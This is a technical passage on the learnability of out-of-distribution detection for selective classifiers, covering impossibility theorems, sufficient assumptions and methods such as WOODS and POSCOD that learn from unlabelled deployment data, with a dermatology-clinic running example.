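### What a guarantee would require

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard definition of what an algorithm can learn from a sample. The user picks a tolerance, such as 0.01, and a probability of failure, such as 5%. With a large enough sample, a PAC learner's result is within that tolerance of the best one, except with that probability of failure. The same sample size must work for every distribution the data could come from, because the user doesn't know which one it is. PAC learners exist for many ordinary classification problems.

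Franc and colleagues extended this definition to SCOD in 2024. The algorithm takes labelled ID data and returns a classifier and a selector. With high probability, the pair's SCOD risk must be within one tolerance of the lowest achievable, and its ID acceptance rate must be no more than a second tolerance below the floor $\phi_{min}$. This must hold for every $p_I$, every $p_O$ and every OOD share.

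Franc and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn the rule from in-distribution data alone if it chooses from a set of classifier–selector pairs that contains at least two different selectors. Every practical method meets that condition, because with only one selector there is nothing to learn about rejection.

### Two clinics with the same training data

Suppose 10% of ID photographs are dark, 10% are blurred and the rest are clear, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. Two clinics have the same distribution of ID photographs, but all OOD photographs look just like the dark ID ones at the northern clinic and just like the blurred ID ones at the southern clinic.

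Let the floor on the ID acceptance rate be 0.9 and the rate weight $\alpha$ be 0.5. The table compares three selectors that meet the floor:

| Selector | OOD acceptance rate, north | OOD acceptance rate, south | SCOD risk, north | SCOD risk, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects dark photographs | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| Rejects blurred photographs | 1 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| Rejects half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

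No selector does well at both clinics. Suppose a selector accepts a fraction $a$ of dark photographs and a fraction $b$ of blurred ones. Even if it accepts every clear photograph, it meets the floor only if $0.8 + 0.1a + 0.1b \ge 0.9$, which means $a + b \ge 1$. The OOD acceptance rate is $a$ in the north and $b$ in the south. At least one of these rates is therefore 0.5 or more, and the SCOD risk at that clinic is at least 0.25 above the best possible.

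ID photographs have the same distribution at both clinics, so an algorithm that uses only these photographs returns any given selector with the same probability at both. Each selector it could return fails at one clinic or the other, so the algorithm must fail at least half the time at one of them. More ID photographs would not change this. Allowing the ID acceptance rate to fall slightly below the floor makes the gap a little smaller but doesn't close it.

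This argument doesn't depend on the OOD share. Franc and colleagues' objective doesn't contain the share, so giving the algorithm its value wouldn't help.

Their own proof is less direct. They translate their objective into per-input costs, as described in the previous section, and show that a PAC learner for SCOD would also solve a cost-based problem already known to have no PAC learner. That result came from a 2022 conference paper, which its authors later extended.

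### What an unknown share adds

The extended version is Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Its main measure is the average loss over all inputs, which does depend on the share. Write $R_{in}$ for the average loss on ID inputs, where rejecting one counts as a mistake, and $R_{out}$ for the average loss on OOD inputs. At an OOD share of $\pi$, the risk is

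$$R_\pi = (1-\pi)\,R_{in} + \pi\,R_{out}.$$

A "case" is an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a share. OOD detection is *learnable* for a set of cases if some algorithm that sees only ID data approaches, on average, the lowest risk in its family of rules as the sample grows. It must do so at least as fast as some rate that holds for all the cases. Detection is *strongly learnable* if the rule the algorithm returns also approaches the lowest risk at every other share from 0 to 1.

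A set of cases is a *prior-unknown space* if each of its pairs of distributions appears at every share from 0 up to, but not including, 1 ("prior" means the share). Fang and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent in such a space. The share doesn't affect the ID sample, so the algorithm can't adapt its rule to the share and needs one that is nearly the best at every share.

This makes the requirement much stricter. When the share is near 0, only mistakes on ID inputs matter, and when it is near 1, only mistakes on OOD inputs do. One rule can suit both extremes and everything between only if, at every share,

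$$\inf R_\pi = (1-\pi)\,\inf R_{in} + \pi\,\inf R_{out},$$

where $\inf$ means the lowest value that rules in the family can reach or approach. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition.

It can fail even if the algorithm knows both distributions and lacks only the share. Take the four groups of photographs from the previous section, ignore wrong labels, and count a rejected ID photograph and an accepted OOD photograph as one mistake each:

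| Groups that the selector accepts | Mistakes at 10% OOD | Mistakes at 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous | 10.2% | 11% |
| Clear, ambiguous and slightly unfamiliar | 5.4% | 19% |

The second selector is best at a share of 10%, and the first is best at 50%. ID data alone cannot determine which to use, however much of it is available. For a single pair of distributions with an unknown share, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable exactly when the linear condition holds. The condition fails here because accepting everything makes $R_{in}$ zero and rejecting everything makes $R_{out}$ zero, so the right-hand side is zero but the left-hand side is not.

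Franc and colleagues' rate weights remove this difficulty, but not the one caused by an unknown $p_O$.

The share also doesn't affect AUROC, which compares one random ID input with one random OOD input. Fang and colleagues proved that if detection is learnable under AUROC for some set of cases, it stays learnable when we add the same pairs of distributions at every other share.

An unknown $p_O$ is still a problem for AUROC. At the northern clinic, the best ranking treats dark photographs as the most likely to be OOD and has an AUROC of 0.95, while a ranking that puts blurred photographs above dark ones has 0.85. At the southern clinic, these two values are swapped. Any ranking therefore averages at most 0.90 over the two clinics and falls at least 0.05 short of the best at one of them. Fang and colleagues proved more generally that if a family contains two rankings that disagree about the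 order of some pair of inputs, no algorithm can learn the best ranking from ID data for all distributions.

### When a known share gives no advantage

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether knowing the share makes detection easier to learn. Their main definitions ignore class labels, so the algorithm only has to decide whether an input is ID or OOD. They distinguish two kinds of learnability:

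- Detection is *uniformly* learnable if, for each tolerance and probability of failure, one sample size is enough for all cases.
- It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always stops after a finite number of samples and meets the same accuracy requirement, but the number it needs can differ from case to case, with no common limit.

Their theorem requires detection to be *realizable*, meaning that the lowest risk in the family of rules is zero in every case. Detection is then uniformly learnable with a fixed, known share strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if it is uniformly learnable when the share is unknown and can take any value from 0 to 1. The same holds for non-uniform learnability.

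To prove this, suppose an algorithm works at a share of 0.2 and we want a risk of at most 0.05 at every share. We set its target risk at that share to $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. If $0.8\,R_{in} + 0.2\,R_{out} \le 0.01$, then $R_{in}$ is at most 0.0125 and $R_{out}$ is at most 0.05, so no weighted average of the two can exceed 0.05. In general, we multiply the target by the smaller of $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. (The printed proof mistakenly divides by it.) Realizability guarantees that the algorithm can reach a target this low.

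Garov and Chaudhuri show that this strong assumption fails whenever the ID and OOD distributions overlap, as they would if some unlisted skin diseases looked the same as listed ones in a photograph. The best rules at different shares can then be quite different, as in the example with four groups, and an algorithm that doesn't know the share can't determine which rule is best.

Class labels add another complication. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, a learnable detector and a learnable classifier can be combined into a learner for the joint task. With overlap, the combination can be worse than rejecting everything. Suppose every ID photograph is equally likely to show either of two conditions, OOD photographs look exactly like ID ones, and 40% of photographs are OOD. A detector trained to minimize its own mistakes accepts everything, since each photograph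 is more likely to be ID than OOD. The classifier then mislabels half of the ID photographs, so the system is wrong on 70% of inputs, compared with 60% if it rejected everything.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Assuming that ID and OOD inputs never overlap isn't enough to make the rule learnable from ID data alone. Suppose there are 3,000 kinds of photograph, of which 2,000 equally common kinds are ID and the other 1,000 are OOD, but nobody knows which are which. A sample of 1,000 ID photographs shows at most 1,000 of the ID kinds. Nothing distinguishes the remaining ID kinds, of which there are at least 1,000, from the OOD kinds.

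If the algorithm accepts the kinds it hasn't seen, it accepts every OOD photograph, so at a share of 20% it makes mistakes on 20% of inputs. If it rejects them, it rejects at least half of the ID photographs and makes mistakes on at least 40% of inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri use this argument to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 20% here, which is no better than accepting everything. A larger sample would eventually include all the ID kinds, but we can repeat the argument with 30,000 kinds, so no sample size is enough for all cases.

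They also prove that detection isn't even non-uniformly learnable if the only assumption is that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. For any algorithm, there is a case where the expected risk is at least $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 16% when 20% of inputs are OOD. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that realizable detection is learnable whenever the family of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification. The counterexample uses rules that each reject a single number between 0 and 1 and accept all the others. If every OOD input equals the same number, the rule that rejects it is perfect, but a finite ID sample doesn't reveal which number that is.

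Stronger assumptions do help. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs described by two or more numbers:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | yes | yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the density of ID inputs (or of OOD inputs) has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | yes | yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum width |
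| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | no | no |
| As in the row above, and ID inputs have a probability density | yes | no |

The algorithm for the second row accepts an input if it is within $\tau$ of some training example. No OOD input can be that close to an ID one, so the OOD acceptance rate is zero from the start, and the ID acceptance rate rises as the training examples fill the ID region. The density limit works in a similar way, by preventing many OOD inputs from lying very close to ID ones.

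Fang and colleagues also found that if ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, a large enough neural network makes detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value. By the argument with 3,000 kinds, an algorithm trained on at most a third as many examples as there are possible photographs can't be guaranteed to do better than accepting everything when 20% of inputs are OOD.

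### What the usual scores assume

Many popular OOD scores use only a classifier trained on ID data. We can work out what $p_O$ would have to be for such a score to be ideal. Let $s(x)$ be the score, with higher values meaning "more likely OOD". A threshold on $s$ can do the same job as a threshold on $g$ only if $g(x) = \psi(s(x))$ for some increasing function $\psi$. Since $g = p_O/p_I$, this means

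$$p_O(x) = p_I(x)\,\psi(s(x))$$

wherever ID inputs occur, and inputs that $p_I$ never produces must score higher still. For MSP, we can take $s$ to be one minus the highest class probability. The equation then describes OOD inputs that are distributed like ID inputs, but with extra weight on the ones that the classifier finds ambiguous. Unlisted diseases might be like that if they tend to look like a blend of listed ones, but nothing in the ID data shows that they do.

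A score can be useful without satisfying the equation exactly, as long as OOD inputs mostly score higher than ID ones. Each common score relies on a different reason to expect this:

| Score | What it measures | What it assumes about OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | the highest class probability | the classifier is less sure which label to give them |
| Energy | the overall level of the raw class outputs | they produce lower raw outputs |
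| Feature residual | the part of the network's features outside the directions in which ID data mainly vary | they differ from ID inputs in directions where ID inputs hardly vary |
| Nearest neighbours | the distance from the input's features to those of similar training examples | their features lie further from the training data than those of new ID inputs |

The assumption behind Energy is especially hard to justify from the training labels. Adding 5 to all of an input's raw outputs raises its Energy level by 5 but does not change the class probabilities. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so minimizing it does not directly train the network to produce lower raw outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

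Nearest neighbours has the clearest theoretical support. Fang and colleagues note that it finds the best rule as the sample grows if OOD inputs are more than some distance $\tau$ from ID ones, the input space is bounded and closed, and the classifier is learnable. They also say that their results for networks support MSP and Energy, but this support is weaker. The results show only that some algorithm, not necessarily ordinary classifier training, can learn to detect OOD inputs with a threshold on such a score.

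Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give examples in which these assumptions fail. They trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A score based on the distance to each class's average features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Scores computed from the class outputs depend on the same features, so they can't recover any difference those features don't contain.

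The same paper tested how much a distance score could improve if the OOD data were known. The team used both ID and OOD images to choose which feature directions to keep in four networks trained on ImageNet. This raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, directions chosen for one OOD dataset worsened detection of the other two. This is the problem of the two clinics in real images, since the ID data are the same but the best selector for one kind of OOD input is a poor one for another.

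The team also trained a linear classifier on examples of both ID and OOD features to tell them apart. Even this classifier made many mistakes on the harder datasets, and the team treats its error as the minimum for any score based on those features. That goes a little too far, since a non-linear classifier might separate the two kinds better.

### How far the impossibility result reaches

Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for an efficient SCOD algorithm that uses only ID data and makes no assumptions about the distributions. This rules out a general guarantee for MSP, Energy and the other scores, but they may still work well at a particular clinic. The theorem is about the worst possible $p_O$, and nobody chooses a clinic's OOD photographs to defeat its detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and common benchmarks have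 favourable properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider the whole approach misspecified. Their examples show that the assumptions can fail on ordinary images, even without an adversary. But both views allow for a score that works well on pictures of coffee mugs and poorly on unlisted skin diseases.

A clinic can still use fresh labelled ID photographs to set the ID acceptance rate and measure the selective risk, but it can't use them to put a useful limit on the OOD acceptance rate. A larger ID training set or a more accurate classifier may lower that rate in practice, but the clinic needs some evidence about the OOD inputs it receives to check whether it does. That evidence can come from known OOD examples or from an unlabelled sample of deployment inputs that contains some OOD ones.

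## How is the rule learned from unlabelled deployment data?

A clinic can record the photographs that its app receives and compare them with known ID photographs. Kinds of photograph that are more common among the recorded photographs than among the ID ones are probably OOD. The comparison gives the likelihood ratio $g(x)$ except for one unknown number, the fraction of recorded photographs that are OOD.

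At both clinics from the previous section, 10% of ID photographs are dark, 10% are blurred and 80% are clear. If 20% of the northern clinic's photographs are OOD, and all of these look like dark ID ones, then 28% of all its photographs are dark, 8% are blurred and 64% are clear. At the southern clinic, the figures for dark and blurred photographs are swapped. ID data alone isn't enough to tell the clinics apart, but a few hundred unlabelled photographs from each would be.

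Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, used this kind of data to train neural networks. They assume a labelled ID sample and an unlabelled "wild" sample, which a deployed classifier can collect almost for free. The wild sample follows

$$p_U(x) = (1-\pi_{tr})\,p_I(x) + \pi_{tr}\,p_O(x),$$

where $\pi_{tr}$ is the training-mixture share, the fraction of the wild sample that is OOD. Earlier methods trained on a separate collection of outlier images. Someone had to gather that collection and remove any ID images from it, and its contents might not resemble the OOD inputs that the classifier later received.

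### From the mixture ratio to the likelihood ratio

Put $n_I$ ID inputs and $n_U$ wild inputs in one pool, and train a classifier to tell which sample each input came from. Let $q(x)$ be its estimated probability that $x$ came from the wild sample. If the estimate is accurate, the odds are

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{n_U\,p_U(x)}{n_I\,p_I(x)}.$$

We know both sample sizes, so we can divide them out. This gives the mixture ratio $u(x) = p_U(x)/p_I(x)$, which measures how much more common $x$ is in the wild sample than among ID inputs. Substituting the formula for $p_U$ gives

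$$u(x) = 1-\pi_{tr} + \pi_{tr}\,g(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g(x) = \frac{u(x) - (1-\pi_{tr})}{\pi_{tr}}.$$

Suppose each sample has 10,000 photographs, and one kind of photograph appears 100 times in the ID sample and 190 times in the wild sample. Then $q = 190/290$, or about 0.66, and $u = 1.9$. If 10% of the wild sample is OOD, $g = (1.9-0.9)/0.1 = 10$. If half of it is OOD, the same counts give $g = (1.9-0.5)/0.5 = 2.8$.

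A system that only has to detect OOD inputs doesn't need this correction, because $u$ rises whenever $g$ does and so both rank inputs in the same order. Katz-Samuels and colleagues use this in their method, WOODS, which minimizes the fraction of wild inputs that the detector accepts while limiting the fraction of ID inputs it rejects and keeping the classifier accurate. If the ID acceptance rate stays at 0.95 and the training-mixture share is 0.1, the detector accepts a fraction $0.855 + 0.1\rho$ of the wild sample. Lowering this fraction lowers the OOD acceptance rate $\rho$ without needing the share's value. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that this works only with a limit on ID rejections. With a cap on all rejections, the ID acceptance rate can change too, so the detector can accept fewer wild inputs without accepting fewer OOD ones.

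SCOD needs the scale of $g$ as well as its ranking, because the best score, $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$, adds $g$ to $r$. Replacing $g$ with $u$ changes the score to $r + \mu\,\pi_{tr}\,g$ plus a constant. When the share $\pi_{tr}$ is 0.1, the OOD term gets a tenth of its intended weight.

### When the data determine the share

The wild sample doesn't always determine $\pi_{tr}$, even if it is unlimited. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, plain and odd. Among ID photographs 80% are plain, and in the wild sample 72% are. Both of these explanations fit exactly:

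| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training-mixture share | 10% | 20% |
| OOD photographs that are plain | 0% | 40% |
| OOD photographs that are odd | 100% | 60% |
| Plain photographs in the wild sample | $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.72$ | $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$ |
| $g$ for plain photographs | 0 | 0.5 |
| $g$ for odd photographs | 5 | 3 |

Any OOD share from 10% to 100% is possible. In explanation 2, half of the OOD photographs have the same mix of plain and odd as ID photographs ($p_I$), and the other half are all odd. Without labels, the first half look just like additional ID photographs.

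To settle the question, we have to assume that $p_O$ contains no such portion. Franc and colleagues take this condition from *Semi-supervised novelty detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010), which calls an OOD distribution "proper" if it isn't a mixture of $p_I$ and some other distribution. The condition rules out explanation 2. It means that the likelihood ratio $g$ comes arbitrarily close to zero for some kinds of ID input. The mixture ratio $u$ then has a minimum of $1-\pi_{tr}$, so the share is one minus that minimum. In the example, $u$ is 0.9 for plain photographs and 1.4 for odd ones, so the share is 10%.

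This assumption is weaker than the separation between ID and OOD inputs that some results in the previous section required. Unlisted diseases may resemble listed ones in most photographs, as long as there is some kind of ID photograph that OOD photographs almost never resemble. Franc and colleagues expect that real data typically meet this condition. This seems plausible, but we can't confirm it from the wild sample, because the data would look the same under both explanations.

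Mildly violating the assumption that the lowest ratio is zero does little harm. In the example with four groups of photographs, the clear group has the lowest ratio, $g = 0.1$, so $p_O$ contains a tenth of $p_I$. Under the assumption, the estimated share is $0.9\,\pi_{tr}$ instead of $\pi_{tr}$, and the estimated ratios of the four groups are 0, 0.22, 3.2 and 35 instead of 0.1, 0.3, 3 and 32.

Taking the lowest of many noisy estimates of $u$ usually gives a minimum that is too low, which makes the estimated share too high. Practical methods therefore need another way to estimate the minimum.

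### Algorithm 1: a sample certified as ID

Narasimhan and colleagues ask for a third sample, made up of inputs that are certain not to be OOD, meaning that $p_O(x) = 0$ for each of them. Their Algorithm 1 then works as follows:

1. Train a network with one output for each class and an extra output $s(x)$. The loss has an ordinary classification part for the labelled ID data and another part that pushes $s$ up on ID inputs and down on wild ones. The two samples have equal weight in this second part, whatever their sizes, so $e^{-s(x)}$ estimates $u(x)$.
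2. Average $e^{-s(x)}$ over the certified sample. Since $g = 0$ there, the average estimates $1-\pi_{tr}$.
3. Use this estimate in the correction above to get $g(x)$ for any input.
4. Use the class probabilities to get $r(x)$, and combine $r$ and $g$ in the linear rule with the chosen weights.

For example, if the average in step 2 is 0.9, the estimated share is 10%, and an input with $e^{-s} = 1.9$ gets $g = 10$.

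The certified sample replaces the search for a minimum with an average, which is much less sensitive to noise, but the sample must be chosen carefully. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using either prototypical training examples or a random subset of the ID data. In their experiments, they hold out a random 5% of the ID test set.

A random ID subset satisfies the requirement only if ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. Let $k$ be the fraction of OOD inputs that fall where ID inputs can also occur. With an accurate $u$, its average over random ID inputs is

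$$\int p_I(x)\,u(x)\,dx = 1-\pi_{tr} + \pi_{tr}\,k,$$

so step 2 gives a share of $\pi_{tr}(1-k)$. In the example with four groups, every OOD photograph belongs to a group that also contains ID photographs. Here $k = 1$, the estimated share is zero, and step 3 divides by zero. If a dermatologist picks only clear photographs instead, a true share of 10% comes out as 9%.

The paper's test images, such as house numbers and scenes, mostly look quite different from the ID images, so $k$ was probably small. I would not use a random subset for unlisted skin diseases, because they can look like listed ones.

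### POSCOD: the share as part of the model

In 2024, Franc and colleagues proposed POSCOD ("plugin estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy"), a method that needs no certified sample. It estimates the share of unfamiliar inputs while learning to tell the two samples apart.

It begins with an ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled ID data, whose class probabilities give $r(x)$. POSCOD then pools the ID and wild samples, as described earlier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ came from the ID sample is

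$$1-q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + a + b\,g(x)}, \qquad a = \frac{n_U}{n_I}(1-\pi_{tr}), \qquad b = \frac{n_U}{n_I}\,\pi_{tr}.$$

This probability cannot exceed $1/(1+a)$. With samples of equal size and a share of 10%, $a = 0.9$ and the limit is 0.53. Even the most typical ID photograph could almost as easily have come from the wild sample, since 90% of that sample is ID.

The sigmoid, the usual formula for a two-class probability, can rise all the way to 1, which is correct only if the wild sample contains no ID inputs. POSCOD uses a "corrected sigmoid" instead:

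$$1-q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + \exp(\theta^\top z(x))},$$

where $z(x)$ is the network's features plus a constant, and training fits $\theta$ and $a$ together. The exponential stands for $b\,g(x)$. The formula is exact if the features have a normal distribution for ID inputs and another for OOD inputs, with the same spread and correlations but different means. In that case $\log g$ is a linear function of the features.

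The fitted $a$ then gives the share:

$$\hat\pi_{tr} = 1 - \frac{n_I}{n_U}\,|a|.$$

With equal samples and $a = 0.9$, this is 10%. The normal model also satisfies the identifiability condition automatically, because a linear function with no lower limit lets $g$ get arbitrarily close to zero. So POSCOD still makes the assumption behind the certified sample, by building it into the formula. If the formula fits badly, the fitted value of $a$ may shift to improve the fit and no longer reflect the share.

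POSCOD divides the odds $q/(1-q)$ by $b$ to get the OOD score. The result, $\hat g$, estimates $g(x)$ plus the constant $(1-\pi_{tr})/\pi_{tr}$, which POSCOD does not subtract. POSCOD then puts $\hat g$ and the estimated risk, $\hat r$, into the score for the weighted sum with a floor. It uses the ID data to find the threshold that meets the floor $\phi_{min}$. The constant changes no decisions because it shifts every score and the threshold by the same amount.

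The algorithm sets the threshold on the same ID data that it used for training. Classifiers are often more confident on their training data than on new inputs, which would make the threshold too strict and the real ID acceptance rate lower than $\phi_{min}$. Setting the threshold on ID photographs that were not used for training would avoid this.

Franc and colleagues tested the corrected sigmoid in 2024 with ImageNet as ID data and wild samples that were half OOD. They measured AuSRT, where lower is better. When they added the OOD score $g$ to $\hat r$, the corrected sigmoid had a lower AuSRT than the ordinary one on all five OOD datasets, for example 4.2% against 5.2% on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs. When they used the OOD score alone, the ordinary sigmoid did better on all five. This suggests that the correction helped by putting $g$ on a better scale, which matters only when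 $g$ is added to $\hat r$.

### Why the training share matters and the deployment share does not

POSCOD estimates the share of OOD inputs in its wild training sample, although its objective doesn't depend on the share in deployment. It uses the estimate to convert the mixture ratio into $g$, which depends only on $p_O$ and $p_I$.

Suppose a clinic collects one wild sample in January, when 10% of photographs are OOD, and another in June, when half are. A photograph with $g = 10$ has $u = 1.9$ in January and $u = 5.5$ in June. Correcting each value of $u$ for that month's OOD share gives $g = 10$ both times. The clinic can learn the rule from either sample and use it in any later month, even if the share changes, as long as $p_I$ and $p_O$ stay the same.

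An objective that caps total rejections also requires an estimate of the share of unfamiliar inputs in deployment. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using the share estimated from the wild sample, which works only while the two shares agree. A new cap doesn't require retraining the network, only recomputing the rule with different penalties for rejection and picking the best rule that meets the cap.

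We can also work out what happens if the estimate of the training-mixture share is wrong. If the true share is $\pi_{tr}$ and we use $\hat\pi_{tr}$, the correction gives

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\pi_{tr}}{\hat\pi_{tr}}\,g(x) + 1 - \frac{\pi_{tr}}{\hat\pi_{tr}}.$$

The error multiplies $g$ by a constant and adds another constant. If we set the threshold on ID data, the added constant has no effect, and the multiplied one acts like a different rate weight $\alpha'$:

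$$\frac{\alpha'}{1-\alpha'} = \frac{\pi_{tr}}{\hat\pi_{tr}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For a true share of 10% and an intended $\alpha$ of 0.5:

| Estimated share | Estimated ratio | Acts like $\alpha$ of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2g - 1$ | 0.67 |
| 10% | $g$ | 0.50 |
| 20% | $0.5g + 0.5$ | 0.33 |
| 100% (no correction) | $0.1g + 0.9$ | 0.09 |

Moderate errors in the estimated share may not change the selector. In the example with four groups, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a floor of 0.9, the selector accepts the clear and ambiguous groups. The ambiguous and slightly unfamiliar groups swap order only if the estimated share is about seven times too high. They do swap if no correction is made, which raises the OOD acceptance rate from 0.12 to 0.34 and lowers selective risk from 0.083 to 0.052. The selector is then the best one for a different $\alpha$ from the one the user chose.

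In a rule with fixed weights and no threshold set on ID data, such as Algorithm 1 without a cap, the added constant also matters because it moves the boundary between accepting and rejecting and changes its slope.

In the POSCOD tests, the scale mattered considerably when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and CIFAR-100 was the OOD data. The AuSRT was 8.9% with the multiplier calculated from $\alpha$ and the floor, 5.1% with the best multiplier for the test set, and 6.7% with MSP alone. Either a wrong share or a corrected sigmoid that fits the data badly could explain the gap between the two multipliers.

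### When OOD inputs are rare

If few inputs in the wild sample are OOD, it looks almost the same as the ID sample, and small differences disappear in the noise. The table shows how many photographs from two of the four groups we would expect in a wild sample of 10,000:

| Group | No OOD | 1% OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unfamiliar ($g = 3$) | 800 | 816 | 960 | 1,600 |
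| Very unfamiliar ($g = 32$) | 200 | 262 | 820 | 3,300 |

The count of slightly unfamiliar photographs varies by chance by about 27 from sample to sample, so we could not detect the 16 extra ones at a share of 1%. The count of very unfamiliar photographs varies by about 14, so 62 extra ones would be detectable. As the share falls, the OOD inputs that resemble ID inputs therefore become undetectable first, and these are already the hardest to reject.

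The same pattern appears in the POSCOD tests on ImageNet, where Franc and colleagues varied the training-mixture share and kept the test data the same. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories that are missing from the ID classes but come from a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO includes cases as close as a marbled newt, which is OOD, and a common newt, which is ID. The other three sets are easier to tell apart from ImageNet. The table gives AuSRT in percent:

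| Training-mixture share | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.88 | 7.29 | 4.12 | 4.24 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 9.67 | 10.27 | 4.27 | 4.60 | 7.17 |
| 0.3 | 10.94 | 10.11 | 4.30 | 4.83 | 7.67 |
| 0.2 | 13.91 | 12.68 | 4.36 | 4.98 | 7.68 |
| 0.1 | 17.20 | 12.41 | 4.54 | 5.52 | 9.11 |
| MSP alone | 17.43 | 13.50 | 9.27 | 12.26 | 11.05 |

As the share of unfamiliar inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the AuSRT on SSB-hard rises from 5.88% to 17.20%. This is almost as high as with MSP alone, so the learned ratio is nearly useless there when the share is 0.1. On iNaturalist, the AuSRT rises only from 4.12% to 4.54%.

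The top row makes the decline look slightly steeper than it was. Its values match the paper's results with a multiplier tuned on the test data, although the paper describes the whole table as untuned. Elsewhere, the paper reports untuned results of 6.37% for SSB-hard and 4.16% for iNaturalist at a share of 0.5. The contrast between the two datasets remains. Franc and colleagues did not test shares below 0.1 and expect POSCOD to fail as the share approaches zero.

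The correction also becomes unstable as the OOD share of the wild sample shrinks. An error of 0.1 in $u$ becomes an error of 0.2 in $g$ when the share is 50%, 1 when it is 10%, and 10 when it is 1%. Small shares are also hard to estimate. With samples of equal size and a share of 1%, the correct value of $a$ in the corrected sigmoid is 0.99. If the fit gives 0.98, the estimated share is twice the true one. If it gives 1.00, the estimated share is zero and POSCOD can't compute $\hat g$.

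WOODS skips the correction, but its guarantee still weakens as OOD inputs become rarer. In 2022, Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved a bound on its excess error on OOD inputs that grows in proportion to $1/\pi_{tr}$. The bound also contains sampling errors, which typically shrink with the square root of the sample size. If they do here, the wild and ID samples must both be 100 times as large to give the same guarantee when 1% of wild inputs are OOD as when 10% are.

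Their experiments on CIFAR-100 show a more gradual decline as the OOD share of the wild sample falls. The OOD images in the wild sample and the test came from the same collection of random pictures, and the detector accepted 95% of ID inputs. WOODS wrongly accepted 45% of OOD images when half the wild sample was OOD, 56% when a tenth was, and 62% when a twentieth was. Outlier Exposure, an older method that treats every wild input as OOD, wrongly accepted 54%, 72% and 75% at the same shares.

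More recent methods try to pick out the OOD inputs in the wild sample before training a detector. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on ID data and computes a gradient for each input, which describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit that input better. It then compares the average ID gradient with the median gradient of the wild sample, and repeatedly removes the wild inputs whose removal brings the two closest together. The removed inputs serve as OOD examples for training a separate detector.

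The paper proves bounds for an ideal version of this filter, which always keeps the correct number of inputs. The bound on the fraction of OOD inputs that the filter misses contains the term

$$\frac{1-\pi_{tr}}{2\,\pi_{tr}}.$$

This is 0.5 when half the wild sample is OOD, 1 when a third is, and 4.5 when a tenth is. No fraction can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when the share is a third or less. A matching bound on the fraction of ID inputs that the filter wrongly removes contains $\pi_{tr}/(1-\pi_{tr})$, which reaches 1 at a share of one half. The two bounds can both be informative only when the share is between a third and a half, although the filter may work outside that range. Abbas and colleagues use a share of one half by default in their experiments, where the bound on wrongly removed ID inputs is uninformative.

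Other papers use lower OOD shares. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses 10% by default, on the grounds that most inputs in practice remain ID, and also tests shares from 5% to 100%. *LoD* (2025) starts from the same two-part mixture and gives the wild inputs noisy labels, so that differences in training loss can show which ones are OOD.

A filter could help detect OOD inputs, but it doesn't directly provide the ratio SCOD needs. If it finds mainly the most unusual OOD inputs, the examples it selects are not a fair sample of $p_O$, and a ratio learned from them will probably be too low for OOD inputs that resemble ID ones.

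The share of OOD inputs in the training mixture doesn't have to match the share in deployment, so a clinic with few OOD photographs could collect its wild sample somewhere they are more common, such as a referral centre. But the OOD photographs there would have to be of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as the clinic's own.

### When the wild sample contains the wrong things

A mismatch between the kinds of OOD input in the wild sample and the test data can matter far more than a low OOD share. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS in 2022 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD test images. With a wild sample that was 10% OOD, the detector wrongly accepted 0.5% of these test images when the sample's OOD images were also house numbers, and 72% when they were random pictures. The training lengths also differed, but this can hardly explain such a large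 gap. Even when the wild sample consisted entirely of random pictures, the detector accepted 62%.

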